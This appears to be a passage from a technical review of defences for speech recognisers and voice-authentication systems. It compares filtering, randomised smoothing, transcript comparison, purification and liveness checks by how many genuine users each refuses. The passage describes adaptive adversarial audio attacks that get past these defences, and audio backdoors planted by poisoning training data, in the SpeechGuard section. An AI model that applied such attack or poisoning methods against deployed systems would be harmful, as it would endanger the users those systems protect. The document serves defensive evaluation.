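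The mildest setting therefore barely affects the recognition of ordinary speech, but it doesn't stop the attack. It is meant to make attacks audible, and 355 participants in a listening test easily distinguished normal recordings from adversarial examples made against the defended system. This protects users only if they are in the room and become suspicious of the noise.

Retraining the recogniser limits the loss of accuracy. Filtered speech raised the original recogniser's word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%, a larger increase than the tightest setting caused after retraining. A manufacturer that added the filter to an existing product without retraining the recogniser could expect a similar problem.

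The filter's effect on recognition is harder to predict in a noisy room. A loud extractor fan masks some of the speech around it, so the filter might delete faint speech sounds that the recogniser could have used. Tests on newspaper sentences recorded in good conditions would not show this.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Olivier and Raj took the opposite approach and added sound. Their method, randomised smoothing, relies on an attacker's changes being small and precisely chosen. If the system adds much louder random noise, the altered recording and the original become hard to tell apart, and the recogniser should treat them alike.

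The noise also makes the recogniser less accurate. In Olivier and Raj's tests on audiobook recordings, light noise raised the word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a recogniser from the mid-2010s, from 9.7% to 27%, and noise twice as strong raised it to 63%. To recover the lost accuracy, the system makes 16 copies of the recording with different random noise, transcribes each one and takes a vote on each word. Voting on whole sentences did not work, because 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj also retrained the recogniser on noisy speech or, where that was impractical, cleaned up the noisy copies with speech-enhancement software.

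The test of the complete defence used 100 recordings. The adaptive attack averaged its calculations over 16 draws of the random noise to account for it, and kept searching for the quietest change that worked. The table gives the loudness of that change as a signal-to-noise ratio, where a lower number means a louder attack. Above about 20 to 25 dB, people would find the change hard to hear.

| Version of the recogniser | Word error rate without an attack | Signal-to-noise ratio needed by the attack |
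|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Light noise, retrained | 11% | 14 dB |
| Light noise, not retrained | 17% | 10 dB |
| Strong noise, retrained | 14% | 8 dB |
| Strong noise, not retrained | 31% | 5 dB |

In every row, the attack made the recogniser output the attacker's sentence almost word for word. The defence only forced the attacker to be louder. With strong noise and retraining, the attacker's change to the audio had to be about nine times as large as for the undefended recogniser, but the recogniser made six more errors per hundred words of ordinary speech.

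MP3 compression seems to be a good compromise here, since it gives most of the protection of light noise and lowers accuracy by only one point. It was less effective against attacks that merely garble the transcript. These attacks made the output completely wrong at 25 dB for the undefended recogniser, at 20 dB for the MP3 version, and at 10 to 15 dB for the smoothed versions.

Light noise may also reduce accuracy less than the table suggests. On the full set of test recordings, the retrained version had a word error rate of 9%, slightly better than the undefended recogniser's 9.7%, so the three-point loss on the first 100 recordings could be partly chance. With strong noise, the error rate on the full set was 12%, so that loss of accuracy looks real.

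Smoothing can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, with random noise of standard deviation σ added, the transcript stays within a given word error rate of some sentence with probability p, and that p is more than one half. Olivier and Raj prove that it will still do so more often than not after any change to the waveform smaller than

R = σ × z(p),

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For light noise (σ = 0.01) and p = 90%, R is about 0.013. If p is only 60%, R falls to about 0.0025, so speech that the recogniser transcribes inconsistently gets a much weaker guarantee. Establishing p with confidence takes thousands of transcriptions of each recording, which is impractical for a device that has to answer at once.

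### Comparing two transcripts

Another defence leaves the recogniser unchanged and checks whether its transcript changes too easily. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes a recording and a transformed copy, then counts the characters that differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it flags the recording as an attack. In one example, all five transformations tried left the transcript of the genuine sentence "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" unchanged. The transcript of an adversarial version, initially "browse to evil dot com", mostly reverted to something like the original sentence.

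The transformations must be strong enough to disrupt an attack but too weak to change the transcripts of genuine speech. The simplest lower the sampling rate, round the sound values more coarsely or turn down high and low frequencies. Two others discard more information. One reduces the sound to a mel spectrogram, a coarse record of how loud each pitch range is over time, and rebuilds the sound from that. The other, linear predictive coding, models the sound as the output of a simplified human vocal tract.

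Hussain and colleagues tested these five transformations on 100 clips from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. In tests of targeted attacks by attackers unaware of the defence, all five correctly classified at least 95% of the clips. For two of the three targeted attacks, they report very high detection and no false rejections. But with only 100 clips, they could easily have seen no false rejections even if the real rate were as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone who gave 20 commands a day would have one refused roughly every other day.

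To defeat the check, an adaptive attacker has to find a change to the audio that produces the same false transcript before and after the transformation. This was easy for the three simple transformations, which then did no better than guessing. For the other two, the attacker had to make the change much louder.

| Limit on the attacker's change | Mel spectrogram: correct decisions | Linear predictive coding: correct decisions |
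|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.5% | 86.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The limits apply to each sound value, on a scale that runs to about 32,768. Without a defence, the attacker needed an average change of only 81. A change of 500 is fairly noticeable, and successful changes at the highest limit averaged more than 2,000.

A score of 95.5% does not show how often the system would refuse a legitimate user. If the score covers all 100 genuine clips and their 100 attacked versions, the system made nine mistakes, of which zero to nine could have been false rejections. Hussain and colleagues recommend the mel spectrogram for consumer products because it caught the largest share of adaptive attacks at very low false rejection rates, which they consider essential where genuine commands far outnumber attacks.

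Users may also have to wait longer. The recogniser has to transcribe everything twice, although it can do both at once. The mel transformation took an average of 0.57 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor, which was modest compared with the 2.54 seconds the recogniser took on the same machine.

Transcripts can also be unstable when there is no attack. If a recogniser handles someone's accent or a noisy line poorly, a slight change in the sound may replace one wrong transcript with another. The check would then refuse users whom the recogniser already serves badly. Common Voice probably includes some such speakers, but the main results combine all 100 clips rather than reporting these speakers separately.

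### Wake words and spoken keywords

Many devices use a small model that recognises only a wake word or a few commands. This task is simpler than full transcription, so a defence may reduce accuracy less. EKOS, a defence for wake-word detectors, combines several models trained on different harmonics of speech, so an attacker has to alter more of the sound to fool them together. Its developers report no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech, which is plausible because models with different weaknesses can correct some of each other's mistakes.

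*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), the online version of a 2024 conference paper, is about a threat called a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger sound to a few training recordings and labels them all as the same command. The trained model works normally until it receives the trigger, then outputs the attacker's command whatever the user has said. In the paper's experiments, altering 1% of the training recordings was enough to make the trigger work more than 99% of the time.

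Xin and Lv's detector mixes each incoming command with other recordings and checks how much the model's answers vary. Mixing usually changes the answer to an ordinary command, but a command containing a trigger keeps getting the same answer. The detector therefore flags recordings whose answers vary too little, whereas the comparison of transcripts flags those that vary too much. It might refuse very clear speakers more often than hesitant ones, though they did not compare speakers.

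They used 1,000 clean recordings to set the threshold for a chosen false rejection rate, then measured how many triggered recordings the detector missed. The table gives some of their results for two types of neural network.

| Network and task | Trigger | Missed at 1% false rejection | Missed at 2% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, spoken commands | Environmental noise | 1.50% | 1.10% | 0.75% |
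| Convolutional, spoken commands | 6 kHz pulse | 0.70% | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| Recurrent with attention, spoken commands | Environmental noise | 16.10% | 11.15% | 6.50% |
| Recurrent with attention, spoken commands | 6 kHz pulse | 9.95% | 7.50% | 5.20% |
| Recurrent with attention, spoken digits | Environmental noise | 11.40% | 11.05% | 10.00% |

Someone who gives 20 commands a day would have one refused about every five days at the 1% setting and about one every day at the 5% setting. For the recurrent network, moving from the 1% to the 5% setting cut missed attacks from 16.1% to 6.5% in one case but only from 11.4% to 10% in another. The convolutional network missed at most 1.5% of attacks even at the most lenient setting, so the choice of model mattered more than the threshold.

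SpeechGuard can try to remove the trigger from a flagged command and recognise what remains, instead of refusing the command, so a false alarm does less harm. When Xin and Lv applied this process to clean recordings, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 10.6 percentage points for the 6 kHz pulse and environmental noise. It fell by 14.1 to 36.5 points for random noise, because that trigger is spread across the same frequencies as speech and removing it damages the words.

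In the worst of these cases, the model still recognised about 60% of clean commands, so at the 5% setting a user would lose about two commands in a hundred instead of five, if the flagged commands are typical. Xin and Lv did not test a trigger designed to evade their detector, so these figures may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

### Why ultrasonic attacks should be cheap to block

Removing a trigger did the least harm when its frequencies overlapped little with those of speech. Ultrasonic commands should be an extreme case, because ultrasound starts at around 20,000 Hz, and Eisenhofer and colleagues put the range of the human voice at about 300 to 5,000 Hz. A barrier that blocked everything above the limit of hearing would remove the attack and leave speech almost untouched.

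The barrier has to stop the ultrasound before it reaches the microphone, because the microphone turns it into a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies. A simple frequency filter in software cannot separate that copy from a real voice, so the frequency limits in *DOMPTEUR* would not stop such an attack, even though they have no drawback for users.

In 2025, researchers proposed an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape lets it block chosen frequencies, as a defence against audio attacks that manufacturers could build into a device's casing. Its usability would depend on whether it muffled any of the higher frequencies that distinguish consonants such as "s" and "f", and on how well it let through quiet speech from across a room.

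Xin and Lv describe the "ultrasonic" trigger in their experiments as inaudible, but its frequency was 6 kHz, which most people can hear and which overlaps with the upper part of speech. Removing it lowered accuracy on clean recordings by 0.6 to 9.1 points, but this is not evidence of how much blocking true ultrasound would lower accuracy. Blocking true ultrasound should lower it less if the barrier is outside the microphone.

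### Training on noisy speech

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) found some evidence that training recognisers to cope with noisy rooms can also make them harder to attack, so robustness does not always come at the expense of ordinary use. They trained each of four recogniser designs in three ways: on clean audiobook recordings, on recordings with varied speed, and on recordings with varied speed, background noise and echo. They then made 300 adversarial examples for each of the 12 resulting models, with full access to the model under attack.

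| Recogniser | Training | Error on clean speech | Error on noisy speech | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, version 1 | Clean | 8.18% | 19.52% | 88.3% |
| | Noise, echo and speed | 8.57% | 11.51% | 74.0% |
| Sequence-to-sequence, version 2 | Clean | 9.23% | 21.08% | 98.3% |
| | Noise, echo and speed | 10.01% | 14.35% | 96.0% |
| wav2vec | Clean | 3.11% | 5.39% | 100% |
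| | Noise, echo and speed | 2.95% | 5.12% | 100% |
| Transformer | Clean | 9.90% | 19.91% | 100% |
| | Noise, echo and speed | 8.51% | 18.85% | 100% |

Noise training stopped about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against the first recogniser. It also removed eight errors per hundred words on noisy speech and added only 0.4 per hundred on clean speech. A user would therefore get fewer errors overall if more than about 5% of their speech were as noisy as the test recordings. For the second recogniser, the threshold is about 10%.

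The wav2vec and transformer models made slightly fewer errors on clean speech after noise training, so this defence does not always make recognition of clean speech worse. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may partly explain the gains. Training with varied speed alone helped the first recogniser less, cutting successful attacks only to 86% and leaving errors on noisy speech at about 20%.

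Noise training is a weak defence. At least 96% of attacks still succeeded against three of the four designs, and three in four succeeded against the fourth. Attacks on the fourth had to be about 3 dB louder, but those on wav2vec were as quiet as before. The experiment shows that one kind of robustness can improve without much harm to ordinary recognition, but it gives little reason to expect much security from that improvement.

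This training can still help people who speak in noisy places. In one example in the study, "soon undeceived" was transcribed as "assumes under seats" because of background noise. The benefit may be smaller for other kinds of noise, since the noisy test recordings were made in the same way as the training ones.

### What the averages leave out

Most of these tests used speech that is easier to recognise than what a product encounters. Carlini and colleagues tested their classifier on noisy and accented speech, but they tested their filter only on American English without background noise. Eisenhofer and colleagues measured recognition on newspaper sentences, and Olivier and Raj used clean audiobook recordings with only artificial hiss added. Pizzi and colleagues tested realistic noise but did not compare accents. Neither *WaveGuard* nor *SpeechGuard* breaks down its main results by accent.

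Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, did compare accents, but to study an attack rather than a defence. He took 100 recordings for each of seven English accents from Common Voice and used them to test one model, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained largely on audiobooks. Even without an attack, the model's word error rate ranged from 19.4% for US speakers to 40.7% for Indian speakers.

Parekh first found the parts of the model's internal activity that differ most between accents. A simple classifier could identify the speaker's accent 96.3% of the time from eight numbers derived from this activity. He then searched for tiny changes to each recording that would both cause transcription errors and shift this accent-related activity. The changes were about 60 dB quieter than the speech, too quiet to hear.

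The attack raised the error rate to 56.3% for Indian speakers and 24.5% for US speakers, widening the gap between them from 21.3 to 31.8 percentage points. It therefore did the most harm to speakers whose speech the model already recognised poorly, and they would presumably benefit most from a defence that worked equally well for everyone.

Most of that widening came from attacking a model that was already unreliable for some speakers, and little of it came from accent itself. When Parekh pushed the activity in random directions instead, the gap still reached 30.9 points, only 0.9 less. An ordinary attack with no preferred direction produced a gap of 29.7 points.

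The small extra effect may still be real. The accent-directed attack did more damage than the random one for six of the seven accents, and this advantage disappeared when Parekh repeated the procedure with the accent labels shuffled. But he used one model and one random seed, and 100 recordings per accent is a small sample for detecting a difference of about one point. He also did not control for the speakers' microphones and rooms, which may explain some of the differences between accents.

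Parekh also tested whether reducing accent information in the model would make it treat speakers more equally, which might work if that information were separate from what the model needs to recognise words. When he halved the activity in the accent-related directions, the average error rate on ordinary speech rose slightly, from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between accents rose from 21.3 to 21.7 points. The error rate rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, and barely changed for US speakers. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that a designer can simply delete accent from a recogniser. Parekh's explanation is that the sounds that distinguish accents also help to distinguish words.

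Smoothing could in principle guarantee some protection against Parekh's attack if he scales the waveform in the same way as Olivier and Raj. The attack's size of 0.01 would then fall within the limit of 0.013 calculated earlier for light noise. The guarantee would apply only to speech that the recogniser transcribes consistently when noise is added, and speakers with less familiar accents are less likely to meet that condition.

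Parekh also states that adversarial training can worsen disparities between demographic groups. If so, average error rates can hide harm to some speakers. However, he doesn't test this claim, and the 2021 paper he cites for it, "Fairness-aware adversarial robustness: To be robust or to be fair", appears to be a garbled reference to *To be Robust or to be Fair*, from the same year. That paper is about image classifiers, and concerns differences between classes of images, such as cats and lorries, rather than between groups of speakers.

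The image result makes a similar effect in speech plausible but does not establish it. A direct test would be to train the same recogniser with and without adversarial examples, then compare the two versions' word error rates for each accent, both on ordinary speech and under attack.

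## Experiments on voice identity and liveness checks: security gained and genuine users refused

A defence that makes a speaker check or a liveness check worse causes the system to refuse genuine users, whereas one that makes a speech recogniser worse adds a few wrong words. Experiments rarely count these refusals directly. Most report an equal error rate, an overall accuracy or a pooled cost, so the reader has to work out how many genuine users the defence would turn away.

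### Altering every recording

Adversarial examples can make a speaker check mistake one person for another. Many defences alter every incoming recording to disrupt the attacker's changes while preserving enough of the voice to identify the speaker.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared 22 such alterations in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, using an open-source system with ten enrolled speakers and 1,000 audiobook recordings. The table gives some of their results for an attack that did not take the defence into account.

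| Alteration | Ordinary recordings identified correctly | Attacked recordings identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% |
| AAC compression, variable rate | 99.8% | 0% |
| Average smoothing | 98.1% | 0% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 77.8% |
| Coarser rounding of sound values | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| Median smoothing | 83.9% | 21.3% |

Median smoothing, which replaces each sound value with the middle value of its neighbours, did the most harm to ordinary recognition, raising the number of ordinary recordings misidentified from two to 161. It also protected far less well than random noise, so a defence that causes more errors for users is not necessarily safer. AAC compression caused no extra errors for users. It was useless against this attack, although it raised accuracy against a weaker one from 18.7% to 87.5%.

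Chen and colleagues chose the strength of each alteration by giving equal weight to ordinary and attacked recordings. A product that is rarely attacked would do better with milder settings, which would presumably cause its users fewer problems but protect them less.

Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker knew about the defence. For example, the attacker could overcome random noise by averaging the calculations over many draws of it, as in the attack on smoothed speech recognisers. Some compression formats with a constant data rate still resisted the attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their attack approximating the compression only crudely, so a better approximation might break these defences too.

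They also tried adversarial training on a neural network that distinguished 251 speakers, and tested it on 2,887 recordings with attacks designed to account for the defence.

| Training | Ordinary recordings | Attacked, 10 search steps | Attacked, 100 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 95.67% | 58.19% | 53.83% |
| Adversarial, with feature compression | 97.81% | 93.65% | 85.50% |

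Adversarial training alone raised mistakes on ordinary speech from about 9 to 43 per 1,000 recordings. Feature compression, which Chen and colleagues devised, groups similar moments of speech and replaces each group with its average. Adding it to adversarial training roughly halved those mistakes and also improved accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to randomness in the grouping, which gives the network more varied training examples. Yang and colleagues saw similar gains on both ordinary and attacked images when they added dropout, another source of randomness in training.

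Against attacks tuned specifically to defeat the combination, its lead over adversarial training alone shrank to 13.62 percentage points. Adversarial training alone did not improve accuracy against one attack of a different type, which manipulates the signal directly instead of searching for the model's weak points. The network correctly identified 0.03% of those recordings with or without adversarial training.

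In all of these tests, the system had to choose the most likely speaker from a known group and could not refuse anyone. Chen and colleagues expect similar results for speaker verification, but genuine users could be affected more. If an alteration lowered a speaker's score but left it above those of the other nine, the system would still name her correctly, but the same drop could put her below a bank's acceptance threshold.

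### Cleaning a recording by adding noise

Purification means cleaning a recording before the system scores it. Several recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise in steps. These purifiers first add noise to mask the attacker's change, then remove the noise and, ideally, the change too.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, found that the second half of this process contributed little. With AudioPure, an existing purifier, the equal error rate on attacked recordings was 3.85% when they ran the whole process and 4.05% when they only added the noise. On untouched recordings, it was 2.90% with the whole process and 2.80% with only the added noise.

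They therefore dropped the removal step and trained a network on pairs of ordinary and attacked recordings to choose better noise. The network learned to add noise that made a fixed speaker model represent both versions much as it represented the original voice. Part of the noise remains random.

The main test used 4,000 pairs of recordings taken from YouTube videos. Half the pairs had the same speaker in both recordings, and half had different speakers. The speaker model was ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used design. The new purifier has a one-step version, a two-step version that adds more noise, and a simpler version that adds the learned noise at full strength.

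| Defence | Untouched recordings | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | not applicable |
| Plain random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |
| Learned noise, simple version | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |

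All the figures are equal error rates. Without a defence, the rate under attack was 69.35%, so at the equal-error threshold the check refused most genuine speakers and accepted most impostors.

For untouched recordings, the rise from 1.25% to 1.75% amounts to refusing 35 of the 2,000 genuine pairs instead of 25, and accepting ten more ordinary impostors. Adding plain random noise instead would raise the refusals to 59, and an attacker who knew about it could get past it fairly easily. Learned noise was therefore better than random noise for both security and usability.

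Compared with the one-step version, the two-step version refuses another 13 genuine pairs in 2,000 and cuts the error rate under an informed attack by 1.8 percentage points. Taking these rates at face value, and assuming one attempt in 1,000 is an attack, the second step is worthwhile only if a break-in does at least roughly 360 times as much harm as a refusal.

A bank that installed the purifier without resetting its threshold could refuse more genuine users than these figures suggest, because added noise may lower their scores generally. Bai and colleagues do not give a false rejection rate at a threshold fixed beforehand.

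The protection is also uncertain. The informed attacker calculated each change through the purifier and the speaker model together, but the description of the attack does not mention averaging over the random part of the noise. An attacker who averaged over it might succeed more often.

The choice of speaker model affected ordinary users more than the purifier did. SimAMResNet, the most accurate of the four models tested, had an equal error rate of 0.20% on untouched recordings without purification and 0.35% with it. Replacing ECAPA-TDNN with this larger model and adding the purifier would still reduce the error rate from 1.25% to 0.35%. On attacked recordings, the error rate with purification was 0.70%, but this figure applies only to attackers unaware of the defence.

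Cleaning also need not harm the rest of the voice interface. The one-step version noticeably lowered speech quality on an automatic measure, but the speech recogniser Whisper's word error rate was 3.14% on 1,000 cleaned audiobook recordings, compared with 3.88% on the originals. The purifier takes about 0.14 seconds to process ten seconds of speech on a powerful graphics processor, so the delay would be slight on a server. One of the older methods in the comparison took longer to process a recording than it would take to play it.

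### Using the change in score as an alarm

A system can compare the speaker score before and after cleaning instead of relying on the cleaned recording. An attack depends on a precise change to the sound, so cleaning tends to change its score a lot, while an ordinary recording's score changes less. *WaveGuard* applies the same idea by comparing two transcripts.

Bai and colleagues set the alarm to flag 1% of untouched recordings, and it caught 96.6% of attacked ones. With plain random noise in the same role, it caught 94.55%. But these attacks were not designed to evade the alarm. An informed attacker already looks for a change that survives cleaning, and such a change might well keep the score steady enough to pass.

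The 1% includes recordings of ordinary impostors, so it only approximates the false rejection rate for owners. If it applied equally to owners, a line that hung up on every flagged caller would refuse 20 of every 2,000 genuine callers, in addition to those the speaker check already refuses. Cleaning every recording would add only about ten refusals. With attacks as rare as on the phone line described earlier, nearly all flagged callers would be genuine, so the alarm seems better suited to triggering an extra question than to ending the call.

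### Joining a spoof detector to a speaker check

Cloned voices need a different defence, because a cloned voice may match the genuine user's. Systems usually add a spoof detector to the speaker check. The two can run in series with separate thresholds, or the system can combine their scores and make one decision.

How it combines them makes a large difference. Suppose the speaker score is 5, strongly in favour of the claimed speaker, and the spoof score is −2, which suggests a fake. Their average is 1.5, so a system with a threshold of 0 would accept the caller. Kurnaz and colleagues instead use the rule

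combined score = −log[(1 − ρ) × e^(−speaker score) + ρ × e^(−spoof score)],

where both scores are log-likelihood ratios and ρ sets how much the spoof score counts. With ρ at one half, the combined score is about −1.3 and the system refuses. Strong evidence about the voice can no longer cancel strong evidence of a fake.

In a preliminary test, replacing a linear combination with this rule cut the equal error rate from 26.8% to 17.8% for crafted input and from 2.2% to 1.7% for ordinary impostors. The system made better use of the same two scores, so it accepted fewer attacks and also refused fewer genuine users.

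Training the two parts together had a less convenient result. The table compares a jointly trained system with separately trained parts whose scores were combined by the rule above. Both were tested on the latest ASVspoof data, which covers 737 speakers and 16 types of attack.

| System | Lowest pooled cost | Equal error rate, ordinary impostors | Equal error rate, crafted input |
|---|---|---|---|
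| Trained separately | 0.251 | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Trained together | 0.196 | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Joint training improved the a-DCF, the pooled measure explained earlier, by making the system better at refusing crafted input, but it also made the system worse at telling people apart. Which system refuses fewer genuine users therefore depends on the kind of impostor. When both systems are set to accept 7.6% of crafted input, the joint system refuses 7.6% of genuine users and the separately trained one refuses more than 11.9%. If the only impostors are other people using their own voices, the separately trained system does better, and can accept 4.2% of them while refusing 4.2% of genuine users.

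Kurnaz and colleagues attribute the loss to their choice of costs, which weighted accepted fakes twice as heavily as accepted ordinary impostors. This may be only part of the explanation, because the equal error rate for ordinary impostors was still 7.9% when they retrained the system with the cost of accepted fakes set to zero. But another part of the training objective still penalised accepted fakes, so this experiment does not settle the question.

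Their main results do not give the false rejection rate at the threshold with the lowest cost. They plot the trade-off between refusals and acceptances, but the main score combines three error rates. With their settings, a system that refused everybody would score 1, so a score of 0.196 could come from any false rejection rate up to 19.6%. For example, a system that refused 10% of genuine users and accepted 5% of ordinary impostors and 6.1% of crafted input would score almost exactly that.

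The pooled rates also average over large differences between attacks. The joint system's equal error rate was 1.0% for one kind of synthetic speech and 24.2% for another. At that second rate, a bank facing mainly the second kind would have to refuse about a quarter of its genuine callers to block about three-quarters of the fakes. Joint training would not help, since the separately trained system's error rate for this kind was slightly lower, at 23.5%.

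Tan and colleagues use one model for the whole decision. It takes the enrolled recording and the new one together and scores three possibilities: the claimed speaker, another live person, or a fake. On SpoofCeleb, a collection based on YouTube recordings, its lowest pooled cost was 0.130, against 0.238 for an earlier single-model system. On ASVspoof data it was slightly worse than the earlier system, at 0.603 against 0.588. These costs are not comparable with those of Kurnaz and colleagues, because the two teams assumed different shares of ordinary impostors and different costs for each error.

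Tan and colleagues report only the pooled cost, so the number of refusals is even less certain. If each false acceptance counts as ten refusals, as in the ASVspoof competition, the false rejection rate could be as high as 38% at a cost of 0.603. The SpoofCeleb result implies a maximum of about 8%.

Their design can help people it wrongly refuses, because it keeps evidence of a wrong speaker separate from evidence of a fake voice. A bank could ask a caller with a poor voice match to repeat a phrase, and offer a caller whose voice seems synthetic another way to prove their identity. If the system only returns a refusal, the bank can't tell which fallback would be more useful.

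Asking for more speech may not help this kind of system. In preliminary tests, the pooled cost was 0.213 with two-second clips and 0.262 with five-second clips. It also rose when the model received two to four enrolled recordings instead of one. Tan and colleagues suggest that extra speech introduces variation that interferes with the comparison. Apple's method, by contrast, builds up a profile over many uses. These results come from one model and one set of recordings, and a model designed to use longer speech might behave differently.

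The single model's results also show that a check may be of little use when attacks are rare. Tan and colleagues lowered the assumed attack rate from 5% to 0.5% and let the model adjust its decisions to the new rate. The pooled cost was 0.856, not much better than the trivial alternative's 1. Without the adjustment, it was 0.925.

### Cleaning can remove the signs of a fake

Purifying a recording before it reaches the spoof detector could remove the faint traces of synthesis that the detector relies on, because they resemble the imperfections a purifier removes. This is less of a risk for a speaker check, which relies on the characteristics of a voice that a purifier is designed to keep.

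Kayhan and Yan (2026) argue in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that strong purification can erase the artefacts that reveal a cloned voice along with the attacker's changes, while weak purification may leave both in place. The danger is greatest with purifiers built for speech recognition, because they are designed to recover the words, and a cloned voice still has the right words after its artefacts are removed.

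Cleaning the audio too much may make the detector accept a fake it would otherwise have caught. This would harm security, whereas defences usually harm usability. A designer who then tightened the threshold to catch the cleaned fakes would refuse more genuine speakers.

Kayhan and Yan's solution is to clean only the recordings that appear to need it. Their system lightly cleans a copy of each recording and compares the detector's scores for the copy and the original. If the scores differ by more than a threshold set on unattacked recordings, the system cleans the recording much more strongly and the detector classifies the result. Otherwise, it passes the original on unchanged. They also trained their purifier on both fake and genuine speech so that it would not make every recording resemble a live person's speech.

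They report that this left unattacked recordings nearly unaffected, protected better than nine other defences against attackers unaware of it, and remained effective against attackers who knew about it. A false alarm is less serious in this design than in one that refuses flagged callers, because the flagged recording still gets a decision. The remaining risk is to people whose recordings routinely trigger strong cleaning, perhaps because of a poor phone line.

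The order of the steps therefore matters in a combined system. A phone line could send the original recording to the spoof detector and a cleaned copy to the speaker check. This would preserve the traces of synthesis for the detector but leave it exposed to adversarial examples, the problem Kayhan and Yan set out to solve.

### Liveness checks depend on the room and the device

A liveness check avoids some of these difficulties by looking for physical signs of a person speaking. It can reject a cloned voice regardless of how the clone was made, as long as it detects that a loudspeaker played it. However, the result also depends on conditions unrelated to the user's identity, such as noise, distance and how she holds her phone.

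Checks based on a microphone array compare the sound that reaches several microphones in one device, because the pattern across the microphones differs between a mouth and a loudspeaker. ArrayID, a research system of this kind from 2022, requires no extra action from the user. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 86.3% as background noise rose from 45 to 65 decibels, roughly from a quiet room to one with people talking.

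That is an increase from about one wrong decision in 80 to one in seven. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the errors were refusals of genuine commands and how many were accepted attacks. If half the test recordings were genuine, an error rate of 13.7% could mean that the system refused 27.4% of genuine commands and accepted no attacks, or that it accepted 27.4% of attacks and refused no genuine commands. Refusing that many genuine commands would make a smart speaker very frustrating to use during dinner, while accepting that many attacks would mean an attacker could defeat the check more easily by turning on a radio.

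Reflected ultrasound gives more direct evidence. The device emits a sound too high to hear and picks up echoes from the person's moving lips and jaw, which a stationary loudspeaker would not produce. The main weakness is distance. The ultrasound has to travel out and back, so for a small reflector such as the lips, doubling the distance cuts the echo's energy to about a sixteenth. One ultrasonic method scored only 41.87% at one metre, though that figure may describe the system without beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction. Ultrasound therefore suits a phone held near the mouth better than a smart speaker across the room.

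An earbud can measure pressure in the ear canal, which changes as the jaw moves during speech. Room noise and distance should matter much less, since the sensor moves with the user. But the user has to wear the earbud, and a loose fit could weaken the signal. Chewing or turning the head might add movements that don't match the speech.

Phones can also use their motion sensors to check for a live speaker. A phone moves differently when a person lifts it and speaks into it than when it lies beside a loudspeaker. This check needs no extra sensors, but someone who leaves the phone on a table or in a wheelchair mount may be mistaken for an attacker. All of these checks would also tend to refuse people who speak through a communication aid.

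A-Live (2026), a liveness check tested on phones, wrongly refused 13 of 3,000 genuine trials on Android (0.43%) and 8 of 2,500 on iOS (0.32%). At these rates, someone who used it 20 times a day would be refused about once every 12 days on Android and once every 16 days on iOS. The difference between the platforms is small enough to be due to chance.

These rates are low, but the number of people tested matters as much as the number of trials. If 30 volunteers had each made 100 of the Android attempts, all 13 refusals could have come from one person, who would then have been refused 13% of the time. Similarly, a liveness check that worked for all of 20 volunteers could still fail consistently for as many as one person in seven in the wider population.

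Laboratory studies of liveness checks often ask volunteers to read set phrases in a quiet room, which removes much of the variation that causes refusals. People at home mumble, laugh, walk about and speak while the television is on. A check based on mouth movements may be fitted to those few phrases, and one based on echoes may be fitted to the furniture in the test room.

Developers usually run these tests themselves, as they did for the purifiers and joint systems. They choose the loudspeakers, the attacks and often the threshold. Their numbers may still be right, but a threshold that separates their volunteers from their loudspeakers may work badly for other people and equipment. Independent testers would need to fix the threshold in advance, bring in new users and rooms, and publish false rejections for each person as well as the total.

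## Comparisons between groups: accent, sex, age and stuttering under one threshold

Researchers seldom publish false rejections for each person, but several studies report them for groups who share a sex, age range, nationality, accent or speech impairment. These studies set one acceptance threshold for everyone, then count false rejections and false acceptances within each group. If a model usually scores some groups higher than others, the same threshold will be lenient for some groups and strict for others.

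### How a good average can hide a bad rate

In the invented speaker check from the discussion of theory, genuine callers' scores average 2, impostors' scores average −2, and a threshold of 0 makes both error rates 2.3%. Suppose the model scores women one point higher than men, whether or not the voices match. Genuine female callers then average 3 and their impostors −1. The check refuses 0.13% of the genuine female callers but accepts 15.9% of their impostors. A separate threshold of 1 for women would bring both rates back to 2.3%.

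For speakers with an unfamiliar accent, the problem might instead be that the model is worse at telling them apart. Their genuine scores might then average 1 and their impostors' scores −1. The check would refuse 15.9% of these speakers and accept 15.9% of their impostors. A separate threshold for this group couldn't lower both rates.

The overall figures may reveal neither problem. If speakers with the unfamiliar accent make 5% of genuine calls, and the check refuses everyone else 2.3% of the time, the overall false rejection rate is only 3.0%.

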